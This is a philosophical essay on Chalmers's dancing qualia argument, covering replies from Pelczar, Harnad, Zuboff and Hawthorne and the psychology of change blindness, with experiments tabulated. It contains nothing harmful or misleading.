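Suppose Bob has a headache and is listening to a song when someone throws the switch, which affects only a circuit responsible for colour. The same neurons are still responsible for the headache and the song, and their activity continues as before. If SiliBob is a new subject, one subject's headache has ended and another's has begun, although nothing changed in the part of the brain that produces headaches. It is much more natural to say that Bob's headache continued and his colour experience changed.

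When someone watches a traffic light turn from red to green, one part of their unified experience changes, and nobody concludes that a new person is now watching. An opponent might raise the same kind of worry about the switch, arguing that the headache, the song and the colour belong to a single unified experience, so that a change in one of them replaces the whole. The traffic light example is a reply to that argument.

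Chalmers can appeal to continuity without contradicting step 5, which says that experience doesn't depend on the past. Step 5 is about what a system's experience is like at a given time. Whether the subject who has that experience also had another one earlier is a question about the past, so the past is relevant to it.

The headache example helps less when the argument is about absent qualia. Flipping the switch is then supposed to take Bob's experience from vivid to faint, and the headache might fade along with the colours. The defender can still point to the neurons that carry on, but not to an experience that clearly continues.

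Chalmers's limit is also rough, and he gives no principle to explain it. The percentage may not even be the right measure, because switching a tenth of the brain that included whatever keeps a person conscious would be worse for his argument than switching a larger part that dealt only with colour. This gives him another reason to prefer the version in which colour depends on one small area.

Any such limit seems to face a difficulty. If Bob survives having one tenth of his brain replaced, he should survive having the next tenth replaced, and after ten rounds he has the same silicon brain that the whole-brain device would have given him at once. It is unclear why he would survive one procedure and not the other. Philosophers disagree about cases like this, but Chalmers doesn't need to resolve them, because his argument only requires one person to survive a single throw of the switch.

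### Dennett's switch between a brain and a computer

The telescope is a better comparison in the story Dennett (1978) tells in *Where Am I?*. The narrator, also called Dennett, agrees to a dangerous mission for the Pentagon. Surgeons remove his brain, which he names Yorick, and keep it in a vat in Houston, where it controls his body by radio. He later loses that body underground and wakes up with a new one. When he visits the laboratory, he turns off the brain's transmitter. He collapsed when he tried this before, but this time nothing happens.

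The project director tells the narrator that the team built a computer duplicate of his brain, Yorick. The duplicate, called Hubert, has the same information-processing structure and speed. Hubert had been receiving the same incoming signals as Yorick, and the team found their outputs identical over days and even weeks. A master switch determines which of them controls the body, and it is now set to Hubert. The narrator throws it back and forth. He notices no difference apart from the click, and a sentence he begins under Yorick's control finishes smoothly under Hubert's.

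We would expect this if Hubert is a functional isomorph of Yorick, so we can't infer from it whether their experiences are alike. Dennett doesn't mention a difference in experience in his story, but we can suppose that Yorick's experience of an apple is red and Hubert's is blue.

The end of the story bears on how many subjects there are. The narrator carries the switch on his belt, with its positions unmarked, and flips it during a talk. A different speaker then thanks God and tells the narrator how horrible the last two weeks have been. The speaker explains that the two brains had drifted slightly out of step, that the difference had grown quickly, and that one brain had since been watching helplessly while the body did things that brain hadn't intended. The speaker says this destroyed the illusion of being in control of the body.

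If it was an illusion, someone was presumably there to have it before the brains drifted apart. On this reading, there were two subjects all along, with matching thoughts, and each believed it was the one talking. Throwing the switch changed which of them was right. If we add the apple, Yorick's experience would have been red throughout, and Hubert's blue. Neither subject's experience would have changed, so there was no change for either to miss. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest we might see Chalmers's scenario this way.

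But the reading is plausible in Dennett's story because each brain is complete and both are always running. Chalmers's backup is a small circuit, and there is no reason to think it is a subject by itself. A second subject would have to consist of the backup and the nine tenths of the brain that the first subject is already using. While the backup is idle, those nine tenths respond only to the neural circuit, and Chalmers says the backup contributes nothing to his processing. If the backup also receives no incoming signals, its state doesn't even depend on the apple.

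The story doesn't show that replacing the whole brain always involves two subjects, either. Before the drift, the narrator's strongest intuition is that he would survive as long as either brain still had a body. He is judging by functional organization, but the voice at the end makes it natural to count brains. The story can pull us towards both standards, which gives some support to the warning that counting individuals won't settle the matter. But the story doesn't give us two subjects in Chalmers's case, because only one complete brain is running there.

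### From one subject to two

If Bob is one person throughout, and nobody's experience can change from red to blue without their noticing, then throwing the switch doesn't change Bob's experience. The principle of organizational invariance is broader, because it also covers two functional isomorphs that have never shared a part.

Michael Pelczar (2008), in *On an Argument for Functional Invariance*, reportedly objects that arguments of this kind show at most that one subject's experience stays the same as long as that subject's functional organization does. They would leave open whether two subjects with the same organization have matching experiences.

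The gap is easiest to see with the two neighbours, Chalmers and Bill. Let E(C₁) be Chalmers's experience before the throw, E(C₂) his experience after it, and E(B) Bill's experience. Let ≈ mean that two experiences don't differ noticeably. The argument then needs two claims:

E(C₁) ≈ E(C₂)

E(C₂) = E(B)

Together they give E(C₁) ≈ E(B), which contradicts the supposition that Chalmers and Bill have noticeably different experiences. Rejecting dancing qualia supports only the first line. The second line compares two people and relies on Chalmers having the same physical makeup as Bill after the switch is thrown, apart from the idle circuit. So a defender also needs the premise that systems with the same physical makeup at a given time have the same experience at that time. In the numbered version of the argument, this premise is part of step 5.

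A switching experiment can't establish the bridging premise, because it only compares one subject's experiences with each other. Even if one person went through all ten replacements, which would require surviving the loss of every neuron, the experiment would show only that someone who had become silicon kept the red experience, not that a silicon duplicate assembled in a factory had it too.

Someone could accept the first line and reject the second in at least two ways. They could say that experience depends on origins, so that a person who starts out with neurons keeps the red experience through any number of replacements, while the factory-built duplicate has a blue one from the start. Chalmers considers this kind of dependence on history implausible, since the person and the duplicate would end up physically alike but have different experiences. Alternatively, someone could say that the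 laws connecting brain states with colours differ from person to person. The laws would then have to differ for Chalmers and Bill even though the two have the same physical makeup.

Neither option helps the opponent Chalmers has in mind much. Someone who expects silicon to produce a blue experience because of its physical or chemical properties thinks that experience depends on present physical makeup. They are therefore already committed to the bridging premise, and have to resist the argument at its first line. There is a logical gap between one subject and two, but it is only useful to someone who also doubts that a physical duplicate of a person would share that person's experience.

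Later, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar also uses a switch and explicitly states a premise of this kind. He imagines Blocky, whose brain is physically just like yours except that an enormous automated spreadsheet replaces the visual cortex. The spreadsheet gives the same output as your visual cortex for every input. Throwing the switch gives Blocky your visual cortex and gives you his spreadsheet. Pelczar argues that Blocky's beliefs don't change, including his belief that his colour experience is steady, and concludes that his colour experience doesn't change either. After the exchange, Blocky's brain is physically indistinguishable from yours as it was before. If physically indistinguishable brains have indistinguishable experiences, which Pelczar calls plausible, then Blocky had the same visual experience as you from the beginning.

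Chalmers turns himself into a copy of Bill, who is partly silicon, while Pelczar goes in the other direction and turns the unusual system into a copy of an ordinary human being. The bridging premise then has to hold only for two ordinary human brains, where people are most likely to accept it. Someone who thinks experience depends on origins can still object, because Blocky's brain has an unusual past.

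Pelczar also wants a stronger conclusion than Chalmers does. A spreadsheet that matches only the inputs and outputs of the visual cortex isn't a functional isomorph of it, so Pelczar must also claim that beliefs depend only on the inputs and outputs of the whole brain. A defender of Chalmers can make the exchange in the same direction as Pelczar without accepting this claim, by giving Blocky a silicon isomorph of the visual cortex instead of a spreadsheet. The defender would still have to assume, as Chalmers does for himself, that Blocky is the same subject before and after the switch is thrown.

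Pelczar's immediate aim is to show that we have as much reason to attribute your experiences to a system like Blocky as to a physical duplicate of you, which is a more modest claim than a law of nature. Chalmers's argument can be put the same way for functional isomorphs, and the bridging premise then no longer needs to be proved. Someone who doubts that even a physical duplicate would share their experiences can still doubt that a silicon isomorph would, but the silicon gives them no additional reason for doubt.

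## Working out what noticing the change would require

Even if the same person looks at the apple before and after the switch, the argument still needs step 7, which says that this person forms no new judgement that anything has changed. Noticing here means forming such a judgement. Whether the person could form one depends on what a brain has to do to register a change.

When a traffic light turns from red to green, different light reaches the driver's eyes, cells in the visual cortex change state, and those cells send different signals to the rest of the brain. The new signals don't match the trace that the old ones left, and the driver judges that the light has changed. Throwing Chalmers's switch sets off no such process. Let s be the functional state of the colour circuit, m the material it is made of, and r the record that the rest of the brain keeps of the circuit's earlier state. The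 opponent of the principle thinks that experience depends on both state and material, whereas the judgement about whether anything has changed depends on the state and the record:

experience = f(s, m)

judgement = g(s, r)

Suppose the neural circuit is in state 7 while the person looks at the apple, so the record is also 7. The silicon circuit takes over in the corresponding state and sends the same signals. The experience goes from f(7, neurons), which is red, to f(7, silicon), which is blue. The judgement is g(7, 7), "no change", before and after the switch, because m doesn't appear in g. For the person to notice, the silicon circuit would have to send a signal that a neural circuit in the same state would not send, and then the two brains wouldn't be functional isomorphs.

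In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff asks how the presence of some chemical in the visual cortex would be communicated to the speech centre if the look of red depended on that chemical. A circuit without the chemical could send the speech centre the same signals.

Chalmers says that the switch could not make him jump, exclaim or even become distracted. Warning him about it wouldn't help him notice the change. He might stare suspiciously at the apple and hesitate before answering, but he would do the same if the engineer had lied and never flipped the switch.

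### Judgements that are more than functional states

How easily step 7 follows depends on what a judgement is. On a functional account, judging something means being in a state with a certain causal role, such as making the person ready to say certain things and draw certain conclusions. The person's states have the same causal roles as they would have had without the switch, so their judgements are also the same.

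Others think a judgement is more than its causal role. Chalmers argues that step 7 is still very plausible on their view. It would be strange if replacing a circuit with another that does the same job could add a judgement such as "My qualia just flipped". There is "no room" for the new judgement, he says, unless it occurs in a disembodied mind of the kind Descartes believed in.

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, disputes this. He quotes an earlier remark by Chalmers that noticing, if it isn't functional, would be "a thin event indeed", since it would have no effect on the system's processing and the system couldn't even mention it. Harnad answers that noticing feels like something, and that the felt difference could be as great as that between day and night, although the subject could do nothing to show it. He thinks the subject's silence follows trivially from the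 premise that the two circuits do the same job, so it doesn't show whether the subject feels the same.

Harnad is right that a subject's not reporting a change is no evidence that their experience stayed the same, but Chalmers doesn't rely on that inference. He argues that if the silicon circuit produced different experiences, the subject would be unaware of a large change, and that such unawareness is implausible. Harnad's main example also differs from Chalmers's. It flips between a system that feels and one that feels nothing, and while the system feels nothing, there is no subject to notice or miss a change. Chalmers's switch replaces at most about a tenth of the brain, and the person is conscious throughout.

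Harnad could still say that the person has a feeling of noticing with no matching functional state. However, the engineer has replaced a circuit responsible for colour, and it is unclear why silicon there should produce a feeling of surprise as well as a blue experience. The feeling would have to fit the change of colour even though no process in the brain detects the change, and it would have no influence on what the person thinks next.

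### True beliefs that cannot reach behaviour

Chalmers quotes a 1992 passage in which John Searle describes in more detail a subject who knows their experience has changed but can't say so. Searle imagines silicon gradually replacing a patient's brain. The patient is going blind, and the doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out "I can't see anything", but hears their own voice say, out of their control, that they see a red object. The patient has true beliefs about their experience, but these beliefs don't affect the patient's behavior.

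After the switch, the apple would look blue to the person, who would be astonished and try to say so while their voice kept describing a red apple. If this were possible, an opponent could accept that experience changes without accepting that the change goes unnoticed.

Chalmers answers that beliefs must be reflected somewhere in the functioning of the system, even if not in behaviour. The remaining neurons work exactly as they do when they support the person's ordinary beliefs, so nothing in them corresponds to the new belief or the astonishment, and Searle surely doesn't mean that the silicon supports these. Chalmers allows that it might just seem plausible for silicon to turn a few experiences from red to blue, but he finds it far less plausible that a spectator's thoughts could go from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" with no change in how the brain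 functions. That would require completely arbitrary laws connecting brain states with beliefs.

Someone who thinks silicon lacks the mental powers of neurons should expect the switch to take something away from the person's mind. But noticing the change would add astonishment and a desire to cry out. An ordinary patient who loses their sight can be astonished because the loss affects the parts of the brain that produce astonishment. After the switch to silicon, those parts receive the same signals as before.

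A helpless witness makes more sense if part of the brain is free to do the witnessing. In Horgan's rewiring example, the central areas are in a different state from before, and Dennett's story ends with a complete second brain that has diverged from the first. Either could support thoughts that the body doesn't express. In Chalmers's scenario, the only spare part is the disconnected circuit, which is far too small to support a frustrated person.

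### When the remembered apple is blue too

The person therefore judges that the apple looks the same. Van Heuveln and colleagues use an account of memory to explain why it would also seem the same. They think it plausible that a system can experience a change in what it sees only by remembering what it saw earlier. Chalmers holds that experiences are not themselves physical states, but accompany physical states by a law of nature. Van Heuveln and colleagues infer that a brain can't store experiences as experiences, so the person couldn't retrieve the old red experience and compare it with the new blue one.

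They propose instead that people recall how something looked by reusing some of the machinery they used to see it, and say that psychological evidence supports this. The renewed activity produces its own experience, which is the remembered look. After the switch, this machinery is silicon. The person still remembers looking at an apple, because the organization of their memory hasn't changed. But when they recall the apple's colour, the silicon machinery gives them a blue experience. The person sees a blue apple and remembers a blue apple, so it doesn't seem to have changed colour. If someone throws the switch back, the person will see a red apple and remember a red one.

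It would be as if every ruler in a house stretched along with the furniture, so that measuring a table again would give the same length as before. This makes it easier to see how a person could miss the change, since they never have a red experience available to compare with the blue one.

It works only if the replaced circuit includes whatever gives remembered colours their quality, though. Van Heuveln and colleagues place the relevant machinery in the visual cortex, because otherwise replacing the cortex wouldn't change the colour Bob sees. But this doesn't show that the quality of remembered colours depends entirely on the same machinery. If part of it depends on another area, an engineer could replace the circuit for seeing and leave that area alone. The person might then see a blue apple, remember a red one and judge that the two match.

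The account also has trouble with a change that happens within a single continuous look. Suppose the person stares at the apple without blinking while someone throws the switch. A driver watching a traffic light turn green sees it change, and doesn't seem to have to call up an image of the red light to notice the change. Van Heuveln and colleagues could answer that even this depends on a very short memory, which the silicon circuit would take over along with everything else. They could also fall back on their more exact argument, which relies on the system's present physical state and doesn't mention memory.

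That argument treats experience as fixed by the state of the brain at an instant. But perhaps an experience corresponds to a short stretch of brain activity, as the experience of hearing a note slide upwards seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that the stretch lasts a fifth of a second. If someone throws the switch halfway through, a tenth of a second of neural activity is followed by a tenth of a second of silicon activity. This differs physically from a fifth of a second of silicon activity, so van Heuveln and colleagues can't infer that the experience is the same. If neurons give red and silicon gives blue, the opponent can naturally say that the experience goes from red to blue. The person would then have an experience of change without recalling anything, but would still judge that nothing had happened.

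So the memory account helps the opponent most if experience depends on the brain's state at each instant. If experience takes time, each flip of the switch produces a brief experience in which red gives way to blue, and the account doesn't explain why the person doesn't notice it.

### Replacing half of the visual cortex

Zuboff's version of the thought experiment avoids this uncertainty because the two kinds of circuit work at the same time. In *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* (*Think*, 2008), Zuboff imagines that doctors freeze him just after his death and revive him when medicine has advanced. They tell him about a gadget that replaces his left visual cortex, which processes the right side of his visual field, and sends the rest of his brain exactly the signals that the cortex would have sent. He complains that this is bound to spoil the right side of his vision, perhaps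 leaving him blind there or making things look metallic. The doctors explain that they replaced the damaged cortex before waking him, and he thanks them for his perfectly preserved vision.

Zuboff considers two versions of the story in which his experience is different. In "A Change Expressed", he wakes up and complains that the right side of his vision looks wrong. This contradicts the description of the gadget, since his speech centre receives the same signals as it would from a normal cortex. In "A Change Unexpressed", the right side looks wrong, but he speaks, thinks and acts as if it were fine. Zuboff thinks this is impossible too, because someone whose vision was such a mess would bump into things and plead with the doctors for help. He concludes that anything that preserves the function of the cortex must preserve the experience.

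The remark about bumping into things isn't convincing by itself. The gadget sends the right signals to the parts of the brain that control movement, so Zuboff would avoid the furniture whatever his experience was like. An opponent who thinks that experience depends on material can say that the signals, rather than the experience, guide his legs. Zuboff also needs to claim that he couldn't sincerely think both sides looked the same if they looked completely different.

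Zuboff makes a better case for this in *What Is a Mind?*. If someone had inverted colour experience from birth, all their colour experiences would fit together, including remembered and imagined ones, so it isn't obvious that they could ever discover the inversion. But the gadget affects only one side of the visual field, so a changed colour there would clash with the normal colours on the other side and with visual memories that the gadget hasn't altered. Zuboff finds it absurd that the person's thoughts could fail to reflect this clash.

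Suppose the person is facing a plain red wall, and an engineer has put the gadget on a switch like Chalmers's. When someone throws the switch, the right half of the wall turns blue in the person's experience and the left half stays red. They now experience a vertical border between the two colours, but they judge that the wall looks the same all over. Even if every colour they remember is now blue, the left half is still red in their present experience, so the memory account can't explain why they don't notice the border.

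This scenario assumes that colour experience on each side of the visual field depends mostly on the opposite visual cortex. If colour experience depends on activity across the whole brain, replacing half of the visual cortex may change it only slightly. The scenario also assumes that the person experiences both halves of the visual field together. That seems safe for an ordinary person looking at a wall, because their two hemispheres are connected.

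Like Pelczar's spreadsheet, the gadget only has to match inputs and outputs. A defender of Chalmers's principle can again replace it with a silicon isomorph, and the comparison between the two sides will be the same.

Zuboff also uses the contrast between partial and total changes to criticize Shoemaker, who accepted inverted qualia and rejected absent qualia. According to Zuboff, Shoemaker thought of absence as partial, which makes it look absurd, and of inversion as total, which makes it look possible. Zuboff argues that partial inversion is as absurd as partial absence. If experience depended on something like a chemical in the visual cortex, it would have to be possible to swap the chemicals in one hemisphere and leave the other alone, so anyone who accepts total inversion on these grounds has to accept partial inversion.

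One might object that brain damage can produce combinations that look just as absurd. Zuboff describes patients with a lesion that keeps visual cortex signals from reaching the speech centre. They may sincerely say that they see nothing while sight plainly guides their movements. Zuboff replies that the lesion separates one function, speech, from another, movement. The gadget would have to separate a function from the experience it is based on, which he regards as a contradiction.

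The difference is real, since the lesion blocks signals and the gadget doesn't. But the second case is probably not a contradiction. The opponent can say that the person's report is based on the signals from the gadget, and that the blue experience accompanies those signals without affecting the report. This may be very hard to believe, but it is consistent. Zuboff admits that he has sometimes found the conflict between his argument and the apparent possibility of inverted qualia paradoxical. He settles for functionalism as "by far the lesser of two apparent absurdities".

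### Thoughts that contain the experience

An opponent might instead look for the new judgement in the thought "My experience is still like this", which the person may have while looking at the apple after someone throws the switch. Here "this" seems to refer directly to the quality of the experience. Sundström (2011), in *Phenomenal concepts*, describes the common idea that we can think about our conscious states in an "inner" and "direct" way, for example by attending to how a pain feels and thinking about that feeling as such. A direct phenomenal concept is one that someone forms by attending to an experience they are having. The term comes from Chalmers, who developed his account of beliefs that use these concepts in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. According to a direct reference theory, such a concept contributes the quality itself to the content of a thought, not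 a description of it.

If this theory is right, throwing the switch changes what the person is thinking, because "this" contributed red to the thought before and now contributes blue. The person can therefore have a thought with a new content while their functional organization stays the same, so Chalmers's claim that there is no room for new beliefs needs qualifying. But the person still doesn't notice the change. Noticing it would require judging that something has changed, and the new thought is that the earlier experience was like the present one. That thought is now false, but the person accepts it as readily as before.

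In *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* (2006), Hawthorne describes two physical duplicates, Fred and Twin Fred. Someone tells each of them that the right side of his visual field will "dance" several times in the next five minutes, but not when. Fred's field stays red throughout, while the right side of Twin Fred's switches from red to blue and back. Since they are physical duplicates, they say the same things at the same times. Each thinks "Thus is thus" on three occasions, where "thus" expresses a direct phenomenal concept.

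| Time | How they form the concepts | Fred's thought | Twin Fred's thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | One concept, from the left side, used twice | Red is red (true) | Red is red (true) |
| 3 minutes | One concept from each side | Red is red (true) | Red is red (true) |
| 4 minutes | One concept from each side | Red is red (true) | Red is blue (false) |

The thought at two minutes is trivial, and neither man could doubt it. At three minutes they both hesitate, rightly, because for all they can tell the right side may have turned blue. But on the direct reference theory, the thoughts at two and three minutes have the same content, that red is red. Hawthorne compares this with an argument about names that goes back to Gottlob Frege. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for the planet Venus. Nobody needs astronomy to know that Hesperus is Hesperus, but people had to discover that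 Hesperus is Phosphorus. Many philosophers conclude that what a name contributes to a thought can't simply be the object it names. Hawthorne argues that anyone who accepts this reasoning for names should also accept it for Twin Fred's concepts.

His conclusion concerns people who hold that physical facts don't guarantee experience absolutely, and who are therefore committed to the possibility of a case like Twin Fred's. He argues that they have little prospect of defending a direct reference theory that applies only to phenomenal concepts, and that physicalists may be better placed to defend one. He thinks it far from clear that someone could, like Twin Fred, undergo such radical changes and still sincerely make judgements that miss them. He also notes that a milder version may be easy to find in real life, if two colour samples can look indistinguishable and still produce slightly different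 experiences.

Hawthorne's case supports step 7. Twin Fred forms a concept directly from each side of his visual field. On the direct reference theory, his thought at four minutes contains both red and blue, yet he can't tell that they are different. The case isn't an objection to the principle of organizational invariance, because Hawthorne's twins are physically identical and he acknowledges that the laws of nature may rule out such a pair.

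One reply to Hawthorne could cause trouble for the dancing qualia argument. Hawthorne suggests that one could use Chalmers's own view of evidence to say that Twin Fred has different evidence from Fred, because his experience is different, and is wildly irrational to ignore it. Hawthorne finds this implausible. If Chalmers accepted it, the person whose colours change with the switch would be irrational in the same way for missing the change, but according to step 8, this person is rational. Chalmers would then have to say that "rational" in step 8 means only that the person's ways of forming beliefs are working normally. He uses the word this way when he discusses fading qualia, calling the subject rational because the subject's cognitive mechanisms function as well as Chalmers's own.

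## Comparing the case with changes people miss in ordinary vision

People miss large changes in front of their eyes even when their ways of forming beliefs are working normally. Psychologists call this change blindness. Simons and Rensink, in *Change blindness*, describe an early study in which experimenters altered a photograph while observers were moving their eyes. Half of the observers didn't notice that two cowboys sitting on a bench had exchanged heads.

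Results like this seem to threaten step 9, which says it is extremely implausible that a rational subject who is paying full attention could miss a large change in experience. But Chalmers claims only that such a subject "should be able to notice the change", not that they always will. A counterexample would therefore need a person whose experience changed, not just the scene, who was attending to what changed, and who was unable to notice it.

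### Four experiments

In an experiment reported in Simons and Levin's *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (1998), a man carrying a map stopped pedestrians on the Cornell University campus to ask for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between him and the pedestrian. While the door hid him, he swapped places with one of the carriers, who went on asking for directions. The two men wore different clothes, had clearly different voices and differed in height by about 5 cm. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the swap.

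Everyone who noticed the swap was about the same age as the two men, and those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people register individual features mainly in members of their own social group. They dressed the same men as construction workers and approached 12 students. This time only 4 mentioned the swap when the experimenter asked if they had seen anything unusual. One of the others explained that she had seen only a construction worker and hadn't registered him as an individual.

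The second experiment used photographs. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated a picture with an altered version and put a blank grey screen between them for 80 milliseconds. Something large in the picture kept changing colour, moving, or disappearing and coming back. The ten observers knew what kinds of change to look for, but they still needed 4.7 seconds on average to find a change in an object that people usually mention when they describe the scene, and 10.9 seconds to find a change elsewhere. Some pictures took them more than 50 seconds. Without the blank screen, the average was 0.9 seconds. These figures are search times, not failure rates, since nearly all the observers' answers were right.

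Rensink and colleagues attribute the delay to the blank screen. A change normally produces a motion signal at one place in the image, which draws attention there. The blank screen produces such signals everywhere, so the one from the change no longer stands out.

*Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) tested slow changes with no blank screen. In each of 64 photographs, one object or region changed colour over 12 seconds while 12 observers searched for the change. At the end they clicked on the place they thought had changed, and they found 31 percent of the changes. Another 12 observers, who saw the original picture, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered picture, found 41 percent.

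Even these figures are probably too generous. A further group, who saw only one version of each picture and guessed what might change, picked the right object 20 percent of the time. Suppose that observers who saw nothing change guessed this well. If s is the share of slow changes they really saw, then:

s + 0.20 × (1 − s) = 0.31

This gives s ≈ 0.14, or about one change in seven. Nine other observers found 92 percent of the colour changes when the altered picture instantly replaced the original, so the changes were not hard to see in themselves.

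In the fourth experiment, colour disappeared from most of the scene. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, had 160 people explore filmed surroundings, such as a symphony rehearsal, in a virtual reality headset that tracked their eyes. Nobody had a task. On the last of five trials, the colour drained away over 5 seconds from everything except a circle around the point where the person was looking, and it stayed away for another 8 seconds. The researchers then asked whether the person had noticed. The share who had not depended on the size of the circle, with 40 people in each group:

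| Radius of the coloured circle | Did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10° covers less than 5 percent of the visual field, so almost a third of the people in that group did not notice that more than 95 percent of it had lost its colour.

Newer work on this effect is still tentative. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues report testing 12 people who had studied a set of scenes. Just before the critical view, half saw a neighbouring part of a familiar scene and half saw a plain grey image. A third of the first group noticed the missing colour, and nobody in the second did. The researchers report the difference as significant, but if each person contributed one critical trial, two people out of six noticed in the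 first group and none out of six in the second. If two of the 12 were going to notice anyway, chance would put both in the first group about 23 percent of the time.

### Attending to a person and attending to a colour

The experiments differ from Chalmers's scenario in where people were attending and in whether they could find the change once they knew about it.

| Change | Where attention was | Once the person knows about the change |
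|---|---|---|
| Swapped conversation partner | On the man, but perhaps not on his features | The two men are easy to tell apart side by side |
| Flickering photograph | Moving around the picture in search of the change | Easy to see |
| Slow change of colour | Moving around the picture in search of the change | Visible to anyone attending to the right place |
| Colour missing from the periphery | Probably near the point where the person was looking | Everyone saw it when the researchers pointed it out |
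| Chalmers's switch | On the colour of the apple | Impossible to detect |

The experiments with photographs and virtual reality don't contradict step 9, because people were probably not attending to the thing that changed. When Rensink and colleagues named the changing part beforehand, observers found the change much faster. They concluded that people see an object change only when they are attending to it. In virtual reality, Cohen and colleagues asked 20 further observers to spread their attention widely and look for missing colour. These observers did much better, but still had trouble when colour disappeared only from the area more than about 37.5° from where they were looking. However, spreading attention over a whole moving scene differs from attending steadily to one apple, as in Chalmers's case.

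The swapped conversation partner is harder to explain by inattention. The pedestrians often made eye contact with the man and took turns talking with him, so it would be odd to say they weren't attending to him. Simons and Rensink conclude that people need attention to see a change but that it might not be enough, particularly if they don't expect the change.

A defender of Chalmers can reply that it is possible to attend to a person without attending to the colour of his shirt, as the student who saw only "a construction worker" did. The subject in Chalmers's thought experiment, by contrast, is attending to the very feature that is supposed to change.

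This reply is reasonable as long as "full attention to a feature" means more than whatever it takes to notice a change in that feature. Otherwise step 9 would be true by definition, and we could learn nothing about the switch from it. We need a way to tell where someone is attending that doesn't depend on whether they notice the change. Naming the object beforehand, as Rensink and colleagues did, partly meets this need.

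The pedestrians also had to remember the first man, because the door hid both men for about a second. They could have missed the change because they remembered too little of how he looked, rather than because their present experience changed without their realizing it. Chalmers's subject looks at the apple without interruption. The observers in the experiment with slow colour changes also looked without interruption, but they had to search whole photographs.

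None of the four experiments therefore combines an uninterrupted view, a sudden large change, and attention on the changing feature. The closest thing to Chalmers's case may be one photograph that Simons and colleagues instantly replaced with a changed version. All nine observers missed the change. The colour change was fairly large, but the brightness contrast hardly changed and the region took up only 1.7 percent of the picture. Simons and colleagues suggested that people may sometimes miss a sudden change of colour if the contrast stays about the same. If so, people may often notice the flicker in brightness first, not the new colour. But these observers saw the original picture for only a quarter of a second and didn't know where to look, so the result is weak evidence about someone staring at an apple.

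### Whether experience changed or only the scene

The scene changed in each of these experiments, but it is less clear whether the experience of the people who missed the change also changed, because theorists disagree about how much we experience without attending to it.

Suppose that a red car in a flickering photograph turns green while an observer is looking at a tree. On the rich view, people experience the scene in detail, including parts they aren't attending to, but can remember and report only some of it. The observer's experience of the car may then have changed from red to green without the observer noticing. On the sparse view, people experience little more than what they attend to. The observer may never have had a definite experience of the car's colour, in which case that experience couldn't have changed.

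*Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* explains that change blindness seems to support the sparse view, while other experiments seem to support the rich one. When people see an image very briefly, they can recall surprisingly many items from it, which suggests that they took in much more than they usually report.

Missing a change is also weaker evidence for the sparse view than it first appears. To detect a change, a person needs a representation of the earlier scene and has to compare it with the present one. Simons and Rensink list several ways a person could miss a change even if the earlier representation was complete. The representation might fade, or a new one might replace it. It might be in a part of the visual system that the comparison can't reach, or in a format the comparison can't use. Or the person might not make the comparison. In *Change blindness, representations,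 and consciousness* (2005), a reply to the philosopher Alva Noë, Simons and Rensink admit that their earlier conclusion that change blindness shows representations to be sparse was too strong. They still find the sparse view appealing, but no longer think it follows from change blindness.

Their point concerns representations in the brain, which could be detailed without the person experiencing them. So change blindness can't settle the dispute in favour of the rich view either.

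In *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz (2020) explains how experience could be rich even though people do badly on many tests of it. She argues that peripheral vision preserves much useful information but loses what people need for certain tasks, including many that experimenters use to probe experience. Other tasks might be hard because they require complicated decisions.

A third possibility is that experience lags behind the scene. In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, people reported the colour of a slowly changing object, and their answers were biased towards how it had looked earlier. The results tended to support the idea that people with a stronger bias are more likely to miss the change, though the researchers couldn't tell exactly when the people who noticed it had seen it. If the bias is in experience itself, and not just in the answers, an object that has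 gone a long way from red towards green may still look close to red. Someone who misses the change would then be missing a smaller change in experience than the one on the screen.

Colour at the edge of vision raises the same question. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review, leaves open whether the brain fills in the periphery continuously or only when the information matters for behaviour. If the brain supplied colour to the periphery throughout the virtual reality experiment, people might have kept experiencing colour after the scene turned grey, in which case they would have been wrong about the scene but right about their experience.

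Frankish (2025) argues in *Consciousness is not what it seems* that cases like the car are a problem for anyone who believes in qualia. If the quality of your experience changes from red to green as soon as the car does, you can be wrong about your own qualia, since you haven't noticed the change. If the quality stays red until you notice, then noticing comes before the change in qualia, but we are supposed to notice colours because of our qualia. Frankish is arguing against the view that we are directly acquainted with private qualities and can't be mistaken about them if we attend carefully.

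Chalmers can accept that the quality changes at once, because the observer in this case isn't attending to the car. He claims only that rational people can notice a large change in their experience when they are paying attention, not that people are always right about their experience.

A defender of the sparse view can also reject both options by saying that the observer had no definite colour experience of the car. Frankish considers a similar idea about a person who overlooks a jar of pickles in the fridge, and objects that a blank in experience would have stood out. But having no experience of a region is different from experiencing a blank there, which is why people don't notice a gap in their visual field behind their heads.

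Frankish himself holds that a conscious experience is the whole set of reactions a stimulus produces in the brain and body when it has enough influence there. An unnoticed change from red to green has little such influence, so it is unclear whether there is any further question about which colour the observer was experiencing.

Which view is right matters less for step 9 than one might expect, because neither gives a critic of Chalmers an example of an attentive person whose experience turns from red to blue without their noticing. If the sparse view is correct, the observer's experience of the car didn't change, so there was no change in experience to miss. If the rich view is correct, the experience did change, but the observer wasn't attending to it.

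### Changes that people can find

A critic might still say that the experiments should make us less confident that we would notice the flip. Most people firmly believe they would notice changes like those in the experiments, and they are often wrong. If we can be wrong about whether we would notice a change in the person in front of us, perhaps we shouldn't trust our feeling that it would be absurd to miss a change in our own experience in a situation as strange as Chalmers's.

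This seems partly right. The experiments are good evidence that people overestimate how much of a scene they keep track of. But when people are looking at the right place and nothing interrupts their view, they usually notice changes, as they expect to.

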